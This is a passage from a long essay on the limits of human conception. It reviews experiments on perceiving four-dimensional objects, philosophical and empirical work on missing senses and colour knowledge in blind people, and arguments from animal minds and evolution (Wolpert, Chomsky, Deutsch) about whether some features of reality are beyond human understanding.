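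He and colleagues describe performance on hypercubes as comparable with performance on cubes. In the second experiment, however, people were significantly slower with hypercubes, and the gap in accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance, as a real difference easily can with only five participants. Participants may also have had an easier way to answer. The non-rigid hypercube made the same turn as the rigid one but with extra distortion, so a person could have chosen whichever object moved less irregularly. He and colleagues reply that making the shapes more irregular did not affect the results, which suggests to them that people were not relying on the shapes' three-dimensional appearance. But people could still have been judging the motion. Performance did not improve with practice, and He and colleagues suggest that participants may have used abilities they already had. They call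 the result "3½-D perception" because people extracted four-dimensional information, but there was no evidence that they experienced a fourth dimension.

### People without training, and unfamiliar shapes

*Exploring the influence of architectural education on higher-dimensional spatial abilities* (Akdoğan, Alaçam and Yağmur-Kilimci, 2025) provides a baseline for judging what training adds. It reports an online test of 101 students in Türkiye who were told nothing about the fourth dimension. Each question showed a drawing of a square, a cube or a hypercube, and students chose between two other drawings, one that could be the same figure after a rotation and one that was distorted. Students got 94 percent right for squares, 82 percent for cubes and 61 percent for hypercubes.

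The 61 percent, which Akdoğan and colleagues regard as encouraging, was raised by two of the six hypercube questions that looked much like questions about an ordinary cube. Students got 72 and 76 percent right on those. On the other four, they got between 51 and 59 percent, where guessing would give 50. Architecture students did somewhat better than engineers on the hypercubes, but social science students nearly matched them. So people probably cannot read a drawing of a hypercube without being taught, and skill with solid objects may help only a little.

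*The perception and learning of 4D object geometry in humans*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, reports a pilot experiment on whether people can learn to think in four dimensions. The objects were chains of hypercubes, modeled on the chains of ordinary cubes that psychologists use to study how people mentally rotate objects. Participants saw flat projections of two such objects and judged whether they were the same object or mirror images. The question is four-dimensional because no rotation within four dimensions will make such an object match its mirror image.

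When the shapes kept changing, participants did little better than chance without feedback but reliably better than chance with immediate feedback. When they saw only one shape, they became familiar with it and got nearly everything right even without feedback. This last result is the least informative about whether people can think in four dimensions, because a person can learn what a single object looks like from many angles, as one learns a face, without understanding its geometry. The improvement on changing shapes is more informative, though feedback may have taught participants to use some feature of the drawings that happened to correlate with the right answer.

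### Telling a picture from a calculation

The people in these experiments could answer many questions about four-dimensional space correctly, but it is much less clear that any of them pictured it. Ogmen and colleagues compare the problem with experiments in which people wore glasses that turned everything upside down. With practice, the wearers could ride a bicycle through city streets, but in general the world did not come to look upright to them. The maze players may likewise have learned to act correctly without picturing four-dimensional space.

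One could use response times and unfamiliar questions to test whether a person is picturing a four-dimensional object. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found in 1971 that the further one solid shape is turned from another, the longer people take to decide whether the two are the same, as one would expect if they were rotating an image in their heads. If a trained person can rotate an image of a hypercube, they should likewise take longer to answer as the angle of a turn through the fourth dimension increases. A person who uses a rule, such as the rule that opposite sides never appear together, has no reason to take longer over a larger angle. They should also do badly on new questions to which the rule doesn't apply, whereas someone with an image could inspect it to find the answer.

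Ogmen and colleagues suggest adapting the random-dot stereogram, a pair of dot patterns that each look meaningless alone. When each eye sees one of them, a shape stands out in depth, and only the difference between the patterns reveals it. A four-dimensional version would remove colors and other aids, but it would be hard to design. The physics of light and the structure of the eye determine how a solid object appears on the retina, but there are infinitely many ways to project a four-dimensional object and no natural reason to prefer one.

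They also propose brain scans. If activity in the areas that process depth predicted people's answers to four-dimensional questions, they would count this as strong evidence of four-dimensional perception. The evidence seems weaker than that, since the same areas would presumably be active in someone thinking hard about a series of three-dimensional slices.

People can easily see the parts of a hypercube in turn. *A Live Experience of Four-Dimensional Structure* reports that the flat outline of a hypercube can look like up to 28 different solid figures, one after another, as a person watches. The paper treats this as direct insight into four-dimensional structure, because each figure corresponds to a partial view of the hypercube. But each figure is three-dimensional, and a person who sees them in turn does not necessarily see how they fit together. Poincaré would have said that picturing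 a hypercube means learning how the figures fit together and which movements lead from one to the next. If he was right, Miwa's more successful participants had begun to picture a hypercube. But none of these experiments provides evidence that people can picture one if that requires an image of the whole, as we seem to have of a cube.

The results also leave open who can learn. One maze player, three of Miwa's twelve participants and one of the six students with headsets did poorly. Ogmen and colleagues suggest that some people may need more practice or different training, that only some may be capable of it, or that people may lose the ability in early childhood. Each training experiment had between three and twelve participants, too few to tell these possibilities apart.

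If trained people come to picture four dimensions, then Helmholtz was wrong about our bodies, and we cannot picture a fourth dimension now mostly because we lack suitable experience. If they only calculate, we may never be able to picture it, but step 2 of the Flatland argument is still false of them, since they have an idea of the fourth dimension. Step 2 would gain support only if people could neither picture the fourth dimension nor reason about it, and Boole Stott's work alone rules that out. The experiments therefore bear mainly on the narrower claim that we cannot picture a fourth dimension, and failures would not establish even that claim until people had trained for much longer. Poincaré had in mind a person who devoted their life to the attempt, while the most persistent of the five maze players spent less than five and a half hours in four dimensions.

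## Features of the world for which we have no sense

We can describe a fourth direction in space by extending what we know of the other three. Some features of the world may offer no such starting point, just as a person blind from birth cannot arrive at color by adding one more of something they already know. If reality includes features as inaccessible to us as color is to this person, then step 2 of the Flatland argument, that beings with limited senses can form no idea of what they cannot sense, might be true of us after all.

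### Montaigne and Locke on missing senses

In his essay *Apology for Raymond Sebond* (1580), Michel de Montaigne asked whether humans might lack one or more senses, since some animals live complete lives without sight and others without hearing. He thought we could never discover such a gap, because no sense can reveal the absence of another. He had met a nobleman, blind from birth or early childhood, who talked about seeing just as other people do. When someone handed the man his godchild, he praised its pretty face. Montaigne also suggested that magnets attract iron through a property we lack the sense to perceive, and that this is why we do not know what magnets really are.

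Locke gave a theory to support this suggestion in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He held that all thought works with simple ideas, such as the taste of pineapple, which the mind can combine but cannot invent. If people had only four senses, he wrote, they could no more conceive of the qualities that the fifth detects than we can conceive of those that a sixth, seventh or eighth would detect. He thought that creatures elsewhere in the universe may have simple ideas that we lack. He compared anyone who denies this because we cannot conceive such ideas to a blind man who insists that there are no colors.

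Locke also told of a studious blind man who boasted that he finally understood what scarlet was. "It was like the sound of a trumpet," the man said (quoted in Spence and Di Stefano, 2026, *Aligning sensations*). Locke meant the story to show that no definition can supply a simple idea.

But on Locke's view, a blind man can still conceive of the thing in the world that makes people see scarlet, and lacks only an idea of how it looks. Locke imagined telling a blind man that light consists of tiny globes striking the back of the eye. Even if this were true, he said, the man would gain an idea of what causes the sensation but not of the sensation itself, just as someone can know the shape of a sharp piece of steel without knowing what a cut feels like.

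### Reid's blind mathematician

Reid, whose Idomenians have sight and no other sense, also considered people who have every sense except sight. One real example was Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight in infancy, became professor of mathematics at Cambridge and lectured on optics. Reid once heard him discuss a theorem about drawing the circles of a sphere on a flat surface. Saunderson had struggled with Edmond Halley's proof, so he put it aside, thought about the theorem in his own way and saw that it had to be true.

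Reid argued that a blind mathematician could work out how the shape of any object looks by projecting it onto a sphere around the eye, the same sphere that gives the Idomenians their geometry. For example, a distant round plate tilted 60 degrees away from facing the viewer looks like an ellipse twice as wide as it is high, because its visible height shrinks to cos 60° = ½ of its width. A sighted person sees the ellipse at once, while the blind mathematician has to calculate it from the plate's real shape, but Reid thought that they both have the same shape in mind.

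Reid knew of no way to calculate how a color looks, as one can calculate that a circle seen at an angle must look like an ellipse. Nobody could explain why the quality in a scarlet body should look the way it does. A blind person can know that scarlet is some quality of bodies that affects the eye, and that it differs from blue as the sound of a trumpet differs from that of a drum. Reid thought such a person could discuss colors in the dark for a long time without revealing his blindness, but would have no conception of how they look. Reid added that sighted people are in a similar position, since none of us can check whether scarlet looks the same to someone else.

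If nearly everyone were blind, Reid wrote, the few who could see would seem like prophets, but an open-minded blind person could find good evidence of their ability. Suppose blind experimenters lay twenty coins on a table, feel which are heads, and ask a sighted person a few steps away to call heads or tails for each in order. Someone guessing would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts. So Montaigne was wrong to think that a missing sense must go unnoticed, at least among people who can question someone who has it.

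Scientists have since learned to calculate much about color. The human eye has three kinds of color-sensing cells, called cones, each most responsive to a different range of wavelengths. In a simple setting, such as a patch of light in a dark room, the color depends only on how strongly the light stimulates each kind of cone, so three numbers specify it. Two lights that produce the same three numbers look identical, even if one is pure yellow and the other a mixture of red and green. A blind scientist could therefore predict which lights will match and which colors people will find similar, but not how any of them looks.

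### The worlds of ticks and snails

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt*, or surrounding world, for the part of the world that an animal senses and responds to. His best-known example, in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), is the female tick. She has no eyes, and climbs a bush guided by light-sensitive skin. She then waits until she detects butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off, and drops. If she lands on something warm, she moves through the hair until she reaches bare skin, and bites. She will suck up any liquid of the right temperature, whether or not it is blood. Uexküll reported that ticks at an institute in Rostock had survived for eighteen years without food.

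Uexküll also described an experiment that measured how quickly events must follow one another for a snail to treat them as continuous. The experimenter clamped a snail by its shell above a ball floating on water, so that the ball turned beneath it as it crawled. He tapped its foot with a small stick. The snail turned away at up to three taps a second, but at four or more it tried to climb onto the stick, as though the stick were standing still. Uexküll put the limit for people at about eighteen events a second.

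The tick presumably has no idea of the bush's color or the mammal's shape. But Uexküll went beyond his own *Umwelt* and described the tick's, including a chemical cue that a person standing by the bush would probably never notice.

### What it is like to be a bat

Most bats find their way by making high-pitched calls and listening for the echoes. In an experiment James Simmons published in 1973, big brown bats could tell which of two targets was nearer when the distances differed by only about 13 millimeters. Since the sound travels the extra distance twice, the echoes' arrival times differed by about 75 millionths of a second.

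We can understand how bat sonar works and still wonder what it is like for the bat. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) argues that an animal is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that animal. If we imagined having webbed arms, catching insects in our mouths and hanging upside down all day, we would learn only what it would be like for *us* to behave like a bat. Nagel allows that we can form a rough conception of the bat's experience, for example that sonar is a kind of forward perception in three dimensions and that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger. But he thinks that each of these experiences also has a specific character that we cannot conceive.

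Nagel answers the objection that there is no such further fact. He asks us to imagine intelligent Martians who, unable to conceive of human experience, conclude that there is nothing precise that it is like to be us. We know that they would be wrong. He infers that there are facts that no human language can express, and that we can have reason to accept that such facts exist without being able to state them.

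If Nagel is right, step 2 is true of us for some facts about experience, but his argument does not support it for anything else. He says that a Martian without vision could understand lightning, because lightning is more than the way it looks to us. Likewise, we can understand what bats detect with sonar, because they detect distance, size, shape, movement and texture, all of which we know from sight and touch. Bats therefore do not detect anything that we miss in the way Abbott's Square misses a direction in which his world extends.

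The limits of what we can conceive may not be fixed either. In a footnote, Nagel mentions blind people who detect nearby objects from the echoes of clicks or cane taps, and suggests that someone who knew what this was like could perhaps imagine roughly what bat sonar is like. In a 2021 study, Liam Norman, Lore Thaler and colleagues trained 12 blind and 14 sighted people in click-based echolocation for ten weeks, and both groups improved considerably at judging objects and finding their way. Human sonar remains much cruder than a bat's. Objects much smaller than a wavelength return weak echoes, and a human click at 3,000 vibrations a second has a wavelength of about 11 centimeters, compared with about 7 millimeters for a bat's call at 50,000.

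Nagel ends by proposing an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to beings that cannot have them. He thinks comparisons like the one between scarlet and the sound of a trumpet help little. He expects descriptions of the structure of perception to work better, though he thinks an attempt to explain sight to a person born blind would "reach a blank wall eventually".

### Fred and Mary

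In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) imagines a man called Fred who sees two colors where everyone else sees only red. Fred sorts a batch of ripe tomatoes into two groups. If someone blindfolds him, shuffles the tomatoes and removes the blindfold, he sorts them into the same two groups again. With twenty tomatoes in two groups of ten, random sorting would reproduce the grouping about once in 92,000 attempts. To Fred, the two colors differ as much as yellow and blue do, and he has given up explaining the difference to his friends.

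Some people are somewhat like Fred. Some women who carry a gene for mild color blindness have four kinds of cone instead of three. Gabriele Jordan and colleagues tested 24 such carriers and reported in 2010 that one of them could consistently tell apart mixtures of light that look the same to other people. Her color vision has four dimensions, meaning that it takes four numbers to specify a color. An ordinary person can calculate which pairs of lights she can distinguish. Jackson argues that we could know all this about Fred, and everything else about his eyes and brain, and still not know what his extra color is like.

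Jackson also gives an example with familiar colors. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white television. She knows all the physical facts about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Jackson says she obviously learns something when she leaves the room and sees a red tomato. He concludes that the physical facts leave something out, so physicalism, the view that all correct information is physical information, is false.

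Jackson distinguished his argument about Mary from Nagel's. Physicalism is not a claim about how well people can imagine unfamiliar experiences, so it could still be true if we cannot imagine being a bat. But if physicalism were true, Mary would not need imagination, because she would already have all the information.

The argument works only if Mary's new knowledge includes new truths, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that she gains only the abilities to recognize, remember and imagine red, much as someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains a skill without learning a new fact. Jackson answered in a later paper that Mary might wonder whether red looks the same to other people as it does to her. She would then be wondering whether something is true, which is hard to describe as exercising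 a skill.

Brian Loar and others have argued that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Similarly, someone may know that a pan contains H₂O and later learn that it contains water, though these are the same fact about the pan. On this view, Mary lacked the concept that people form by seeing red and attending to how it looks, but she could already think about the same property using the concepts of brain science. Someone can therefore lack a particular concept of something and still be able to conceive of it, whereas step 2 requires that they be unable to conceive of it.

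Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. He imagined that her captors try to trick her with a blue banana and she spots the trick at once because she already knows exactly how blue things affect her. Jackson gave up his own argument in *Postscript on Qualia*. He came to think that one could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough physical information, even though this seems impossible.

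Whichever reply is best, Mary's case does little to support the Flatland argument. Like Abbott's Square, she is limited by where she lives, and she can gain the missing knowledge by walking out of a door. *Temperature, Color and the Brain* adds that she already sees black, white and gray with the same cones she will use to see red. Fred's color is harder for us to experience, because our eyes would have to change. But Jackson supposes that surgeons could transplant Fred's optical system into someone else, who would then find out what seeing the color is like. So neither case describes a fact that no human mind could grasp. Nagel's bat comes closer, because Nagel doubts that it even makes sense to suppose that a human could have a bat's nervous system.

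### What people born blind know about color

Locke and Reid relied on imagined cases and on a few blind scholars. Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University has tested what people blind from birth know about how things look. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by color. The researchers scored how similarly the two groups had paired up the animals, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for the same pattern.

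| What participants sorted by | Agreement between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 |
| Color | 0.35 |

Sighted people grouped polar bears, sheep and swans together as white, and pigs and flamingos together as pink. Blind people did not form these groups. This is odd if blind people learn about appearances by remembering descriptions, because color was the easiest of the three features to describe. Sighted participants named their color piles in a word or two, but gave long and varied descriptions of their shape piles.

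Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Fifty-five percent of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, compared with 20 percent of the sighted participants. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Color is hard to infer this way, since a polar bear and a swan have little in common apart from being white. The blind participants' mistakes about color therefore came mostly from missing information, which a sentence could supply, rather than from a failure to understand color.

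Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, reports that 20 blind and 19 sighted people named common colors for 54 objects and judged whether two objects of the same kind would be the same color. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in color, and thought two books were less likely to match. They made similar judgments about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as a green gem used for power, whose colors nobody could have learned by sight. Asked to explain color, about a third of each group said that natural things just are the colors they are, and a similar share described processes such as photosynthesis.

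Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colors various manufactured things would have. Both groups expected more colors in a fairy tale book than in an instruction manual, and their answers correlated strongly with how useful it would be for each thing to be colorful (0.82 for blind people and 0.84 for sighted people). One blind participant said that colors catch a child's attention. Estimates from a version of the language model GPT-4 trained only on text correlated with both groups' answers at about 0.5, so ordinary language evidently contains a good deal of this information.

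Many blind people also know how colors relate to one another. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, notes that many can say that red is closer to orange than to green and that colors form a circle. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly. The blind man's comparison of scarlet to the sound of a trumpet was also more apt than Locke thought. Spence and Di Stefano describe an experiment with 31 sighted people in which red was among the colors most strongly associated with that sound.

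Blind people may represent the same facts about color differently than sighted people do. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which sighted and blind people judged how similar pairs of color words were. Activity in part of the visual cortex reflected the similarity of the colors in sighted people, while activity in regions related to language reflected it in blind people.

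These results contradict the claim that a blind person's color words are meaningless, but not Locke's weaker claim that a blind person has no idea how scarlet looks, because none of the tasks required that idea. However, the participants grew up among sighted people who talked about color. Reid thought that a blind man left to himself would never have imagined light. Nobody can tell us about features that no human senses, so a better test of our own position is whether people can discover something that none of them can sense.

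### New colors and borrowed senses

In April 2025, James Fong, Ren Ng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington reported that they had shown people a color outside the normal range of human vision. The three kinds of cone in the eye respond to overlapping ranges of light, so in ordinary vision no light stimulates the middle kind alone. The team mapped the individual cones in a small patch of each participant's retina, tracked the eye's movements, and aimed tiny doses of laser light at only the middle cones. They named the resulting color "olo" after the numbers 0, 1, 0, which stand for a signal from the middle cones and none from the other two kinds.

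Five people, some of them members of the team, saw olo and described it as a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen. Even the purest ordinary blue-green light matched olo only after they added white to olo. When the researchers deliberately let the laser's aim wander, the participants saw the laser's ordinary green. The vision scientist John Barbur objected that olo is a more saturated green, not a new color. Either way, the researchers had worked out in advance where olo would lie in relation to other colors, but the participants had to see it to find out what it looked like.

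In May 2025, Yuqian Ma, Tian Xue and colleagues in China described contact lenses that let people detect infrared light. The lenses contain nanoparticles that absorb infrared light of about 800 to 1,600 nanometers and give off visible light. Wearers could read flashing signals like Morse code and tell which direction the infrared light came from. They did better with their eyes closed, since infrared passes through eyelids more easily than visible light does. One version converted three infrared wavelengths into blue, green and red light. Wearers could not see fine detail because light scatters inside the lenses, and they could detect only strong infrared sources such as LEDs.

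The laser experiment gave people a new experience without revealing any new feature of the world, since its light was ordinary green. The lenses revealed a feature that we cannot normally see, but only by means of familiar colors. Devices for blind people similarly convey color through familiar sounds. EyeMusic, for instance, gives each color the sound of a different instrument. Spence and Di Stefano list several such codes, including one in which the trumpet stands for yellow. Which instrument stands for which color matters little to what a user can learn, as long as different colors keep different sounds. *Colorophone 2.0*, which describes a wearable device of this kind, notes that no other sense gives natural access to color, as touch does to shape.

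A device could likewise use sounds or colors to represent a quality that only some other creature senses. The user would learn where the quality occurs, how strong it is and what accompanies it, but not how the creature experiences it.

### Reaching a feature without a sense for it

Scientists have discovered such features without being taught by anyone who could sense them. William Herschel found infrared light in 1800, when a thermometer placed just beyond the red end of the spectrum warmed up more than one placed in the red. Magnetism, Montaigne's example, is another case. Birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field and we probably cannot, but physicists have had a precise theory of magnetism since the nineteenth century, based on the behavior of needles, wires and currents.

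In the 1950s Hans Lissmann discovered a sense that humans lack. He put electrodes in the water near an African fish, *Gymnarchus niloticus*, and found that it gives off a continuous stream of weak electric pulses. With Kenneth Machin, he trained fish to choose between porous pots that looked alike but differed in whether their contents conducted electricity. The fish told the pots apart by how the contents distorted the electric fields around their bodies. People do not know what this sense is like for the fish, if it is like anything, but they know what the fish detects and can measure it with a meter.

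The evidence supports a distinction between the structure of a feature and what it is like to sense it. Structure includes where the feature occurs, how it varies, what causes it and what it affects. People can discover structure without the relevant sense if the feature affects something they can detect, as infrared affects thermometers. Reid distinguished shape from color, but color has a structure too, so the distinction between structure and what sensing is like also applies within color. Step 2 of the Flatland argument is false of structure in all these cases. Whether it is true of what sensing is like remains an open question, which depends on whether Nagel or the later Jackson is right.

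These cases may make our abilities look better than they are, because they include only features that somebody eventually found. A feature whose structure human minds could not represent might still affect our instruments every day. We might mistake its effects for noise or for several unrelated puzzles, as the Idomenians did with the effects of depth.

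## Arguing from simpler minds to our own

The case for features of reality that no human can conceive has to be indirect, and the most common version starts from other animals. A squirrel cannot conceive of many things that people understand, so people, who are animals too, probably cannot conceive of everything. This argument, which relies on real creatures rather than the fictional ones in Abbott's story, is the main support for step 4 of the Flatland argument, that we are like the limited beings in the relevant respects.

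### The squirrel and the rat

Hofweber starts from a squirrel that lives outside his office window. Social media are central to present-day marketing, and the squirrel cannot represent this fact at all. Simpler animals presumably represent even less. We can also imagine aliens or gods who stand to us as we stand to the squirrel, and who could list facts that we cannot represent. Hofweber therefore pictures minds on a ladder, with those on higher rungs able to represent more. He concludes that without "some good reason" to think we are lucky enough to be at the top, we should expect to be like the others. (Nagel makes a similar argument about an imagined species of permanent nine-year-olds.)

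Chomsky's rat, which can never learn a maze based on prime numbers, is a more precise example because we can say exactly what the rat lacks. *Cognitive Capacity*, a blog post, describes the maze. The rat has to turn right at every prime-numbered fork (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on, up to, say, the ninety-seventh) and left at all the others. A rat might memorize the first few turns, but to show that it had learned the rule it would have to keep turning correctly at forks it had never reached before. Chomsky does not describe an actual experiment, though few people would expect the rat to succeed.

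The rat fails only because it has no concept of a prime number. It can see every fork and smell the food, so it is not missing a sense, and unlike Abbott's Square it is not confined to the wrong place. There are 25 primes among the first 97 numbers, so a rat that always turned left would be correct at 72 of the 97 forks, and the other 25 would presumably seem to it like bad luck.

A person who had never learned arithmetic would also fail in the maze, but that person could learn what a prime is in an afternoon, and the rat never could. So the argument from simpler minds has to be about what a creature could learn, because people have often lacked concepts that they later acquired.

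The ladder shows that we can imagine a mind above ours, but not that there are facts such a mind could grasp and we could not. And animals' limits are evidence about our own only if we are like animals in the relevant way. Hofweber leaves it to his opponents to find a reason to think we are different. David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, has tried to give positive reasons to think that we are like them.

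### What a large brain costs

In a magazine version of his essay, excerpted by the Santa Fe Institute (2022), Wolpert suspects that his dog cannot imagine that a metal food can is made of processed rock. The full essay, *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022, revised 2024), argues that natural selection probably left similar gaps in what we can imagine.

Wolpert begins by observing that high abstract intelligence has been very rare in the history of life. Complexity alone does not seem to explain this, because eyes, ears and immune systems are also complex but common. He thinks the simplest explanation is that intelligence usually does an animal more harm than good. Only the heart and liver use more energy for their weight than the brain does. In evolutionary terms, he writes, it may be "stupid to be smart". We should therefore expect our ancestors to have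 had little more brainpower than they needed to live as social omnivores in the forests and savannas of Africa.

If a complete science requires mental abilities that would not have helped our ancestors survive and are not side effects of abilities that did, natural selection would not have favored them. We would then lack those abilities, and our science could never be complete.

This conclusion follows, but only because Wolpert has supposed that such abilities exist. The resources that brain tissue requires give no reason to suppose this. The same reasoning would have led someone to expect that people could never understand particle physics, which no hunter-gatherer needed. Wolpert raises this difficulty himself, asking why there is a "major chasm" between the skills for avoiding a lion and those of Einstein. Our scientific ability may be a by-product of some other trait. Or tools for thinking,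 such as writing, may have led to better technology, which led to better tools for thinking. In either case, the abilities that natural selection favored reach much further than survival required, so we can infer little about their limits from the resources they use.

Wolpert replies that the chasm may look large to us but be only a "small divot" compared with everything that lies beyond human thought. That is possible, but nobody can measure the distance.

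Boudry and colleagues report that some philosophers use evolution to support the opposite conclusion. These philosophers argue that we should expect the world to be intelligible to us because our ancestors' survival depended on understanding it. But their survival depended on understanding animals, plants, weather and one another, not atoms, so this argument gives no reason to expect that we could understand atoms.

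### Counting species

Wolpert also offers a statistical argument. None of the billions of other species that have ever lived on Earth has had all the mental abilities needed to understand physical reality fully, because there are parts of human science that none of their members could understand. We do not know whether our own species has those abilities. Wolpert applies a rule named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

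Let *p* be the chance that a species is limited in this way. If we know nothing about *p* at the start, we can treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of finding *N* limited species in a row is *p*ᴺ, so after we have found them, high values of *p* count for more than low ones. To get the chance that the next species is limited, we average *p* with these weights. That means dividing the area under the curve *p*ᴺ⁺¹ between 0 and 1, which is 1/(*N* + 2), by the area under *p*ᴺ, which is 1/(*N* + 1). The answer is

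(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2)

With no cases, the chance that the next species is limited is ½. After eight limited species out of eight, it is 9/10. After a billion out of a billion, the chance that the next species is an exception is about one in a billion, so if humans are the next species, we are almost certainly limited.

Wolpert calls this argument "admittedly crude". It treats each species as a separate trial, but species inherit their brains from common ancestors, so hundreds of thousands of beetle species do not provide that many independent pieces of evidence about minds. If we counted only, say, ten lineages that evolved complex brains separately, the chance that we are limited would be 11/12, or about 92 percent. That is still high, but it leaves a 1 in 12 chance that we are an exception.

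The rule also requires that we know of no relevant difference between the next case and the earlier ones. No other species has written a book, so the same calculation would put the chance that humans have written one at about one in a billion. The calculation goes wrong because we know of differences between humans and other species, including language, mathematics and science, which could easily affect whether a species can understand the world.

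Wolpert's test is also a problem because humans cannot fail it. It marks a species as limited if it cannot understand some part of *human* science. A species that used its own science as the test would find that every other species on its planet failed, whether it could understand everything or was merely the cleverest one there.

We can correct for this with Laplace's own rule. Before we consider anything special about humans, the odds under this rule that we are unlimited are 1 to *N* + 1. But humans have developed science, and none of the *N* limited species did, so by the same rule the chance that a limited species would do so is 1/(*N* + 2). Suppose that an unlimited species would certainly develop science. Then our having developed it is *N* + 2 times as likely if we are unlimited as if we are limited. Multiplying the odds by this amount gives *N* + 2 to *N* + 1, which is almost exactly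 even when *N* is in the billions. If an unlimited species had only an even chance of developing science, the odds would be about 1 to 2. Neither figure is a serious estimate, because both depend heavily on what we assumed at the start. But with this correction, we learn almost nothing about our own limits by counting species.

Science might also be an unfair test if whales or other animals have some equivalent of it that we are unable to recognize. Wolpert considers this possibility but doubts it, because no other species has transformed the planet as we have. He grants, though, that a whale that understood as much as we do would still lack the hands to transform the planet.

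He also draws on the history of life. Except in mass extinctions, he says, the range of mental abilities among all species on Earth has never shrunk. Some of the largest increases came when separate units combined, as when single cells formed animals. If the trend continues, future species will have abilities that no living species has. This forecast is reasonable, but a new ability need not reveal anything we cannot conceive. For example, we can say what bats detect with sonar even though we don't have it ourselves.

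### Whether humans crossed a threshold

Hofweber's ladder has no natural top, but some abilities do not work like a ladder. A child who knows the number words up to a hundred can count further than one who knows them up to twenty, but a child who understands how to make the next number from any number can keep counting for as long as they have time and patience. There is no higher level of ability at counting whole numbers. If understanding is like this, squirrels and rats could be unable to conceive some features of reality without the same being true of us.

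Language is one candidate for such a threshold. Chomsky (2014) suggests that a slight rewiring of the brain gave our ancestors an operation he calls Merge, which combines two items into a unit that can itself be combined with others. "The rat" can become part of "the cat that chased the rat", which can become part of "the dog that saw the cat that chased the rat", and so on without end. He thinks this gave humans an unbounded capacity for thought and explains much of the difference between us and other animals.

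Chomsky still thinks that there are mysteries for humans, because an ability that never runs out can be limited in kind, just as English has infinitely many sentences but none in Greek. He also thinks that an ability without limits would have no reach. The conditions that prevent a human embryo from growing into an insect also help make it grow into a human, and without them it would become a shapeless blob. Likewise, a mind with no restrictions on which hypotheses it considers would never settle on a good one. This is a reason to think that any mind favors some ideas over others, but it does not show that there are true ideas a mind could never reach, even by a slow and indirect route.

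Another candidate is computation. Boudry and colleagues compare other animals to an adding machine and humans to a universal computer. An adding machine can only add, but a universal computer can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can do the same, because each step is simple. At one step per second, a person would need about 95 years to do what a laptop might do in one second, at three billion steps per second, but would get the same answer.

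The physicist David Deutsch answers the astronomer Martin Rees in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length. Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that Rees must mean one of two things. If our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper always have. If the limit is deeper, Rees is claiming that part of the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural. He concludes that people can explain anything that can be explained.

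Deutsch also answers the argument from evolution. In Nautilus' *Are We Important to the Universe?*, he says that evolution produces knowledge only about things that affected whether some gene spread, so no animal could have evolved to know about quasars. People know about them because they can create explanations, which he thinks have no such restriction. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, a conversation with Harris (2016), he rejects the idea that humans are nothing special in the universe. He argues that anything in the universe can affect what people do, and that this is true only of people and any other beings who create knowledge. For example, if astronomers would open champagne on finding life on another planet, then whether a certain cork pops depends on whether there is life there.

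The second half of Deutsch's reply to Rees is its weak point. A chimpanzee cannot explain quantum theory, but that does not make quantum theory supernatural. Likewise, something we could not explain might have a good explanation that other minds could understand. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* goes further and calls Rees's view the more scientific one, because we too are animals that natural selection shaped to reproduce. Deutsch can answer that we have crossed the threshold and chimpanzees have not, but he then needs to show that a being that can compute anything computable can also explain anything explainable.

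There are reasons to doubt this. One contributor to the online discussion says that, given endless time and paper, he could probably work out an enormous value of a fast-growing mathematical function, but he would not understand the result. Someone who followed a weather-forecasting program by hand could get the forecast right without knowing that the numbers were about weather. Also, a universal computer runs whatever program someone gives it, whereas people have to come up with their explanations themselves. We might be able to carry out every step of a correct theory but never be able to think of it.

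Even a universal computer cannot compute everything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Wolpert describes an endless series of imaginary machines, each of which can answer questions that no machine below it can. But he says these limits are not his concern, because we can understand the questions and even prove that we cannot answer them. Such questions are more like whether the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived was odd than like questions about primes for a rat, which cannot understand them.

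So there is a threshold for computation, and people have crossed it, but a threshold for explanation is a conjecture. Deutsch himself "tentatively" assumes that the abilities related to explanation arrived together in a single jump.

### Questions nobody can ask

Boudry (2019), in *Human intelligence*, recalls a public debate in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett raised another objection to the comparison with animals, that other animals cannot even understand the questions they cannot answer. A dog will never find out whether there is a largest prime number, but it will never wonder about it either. People can ask the question, improve it, and look for ways to answer it.

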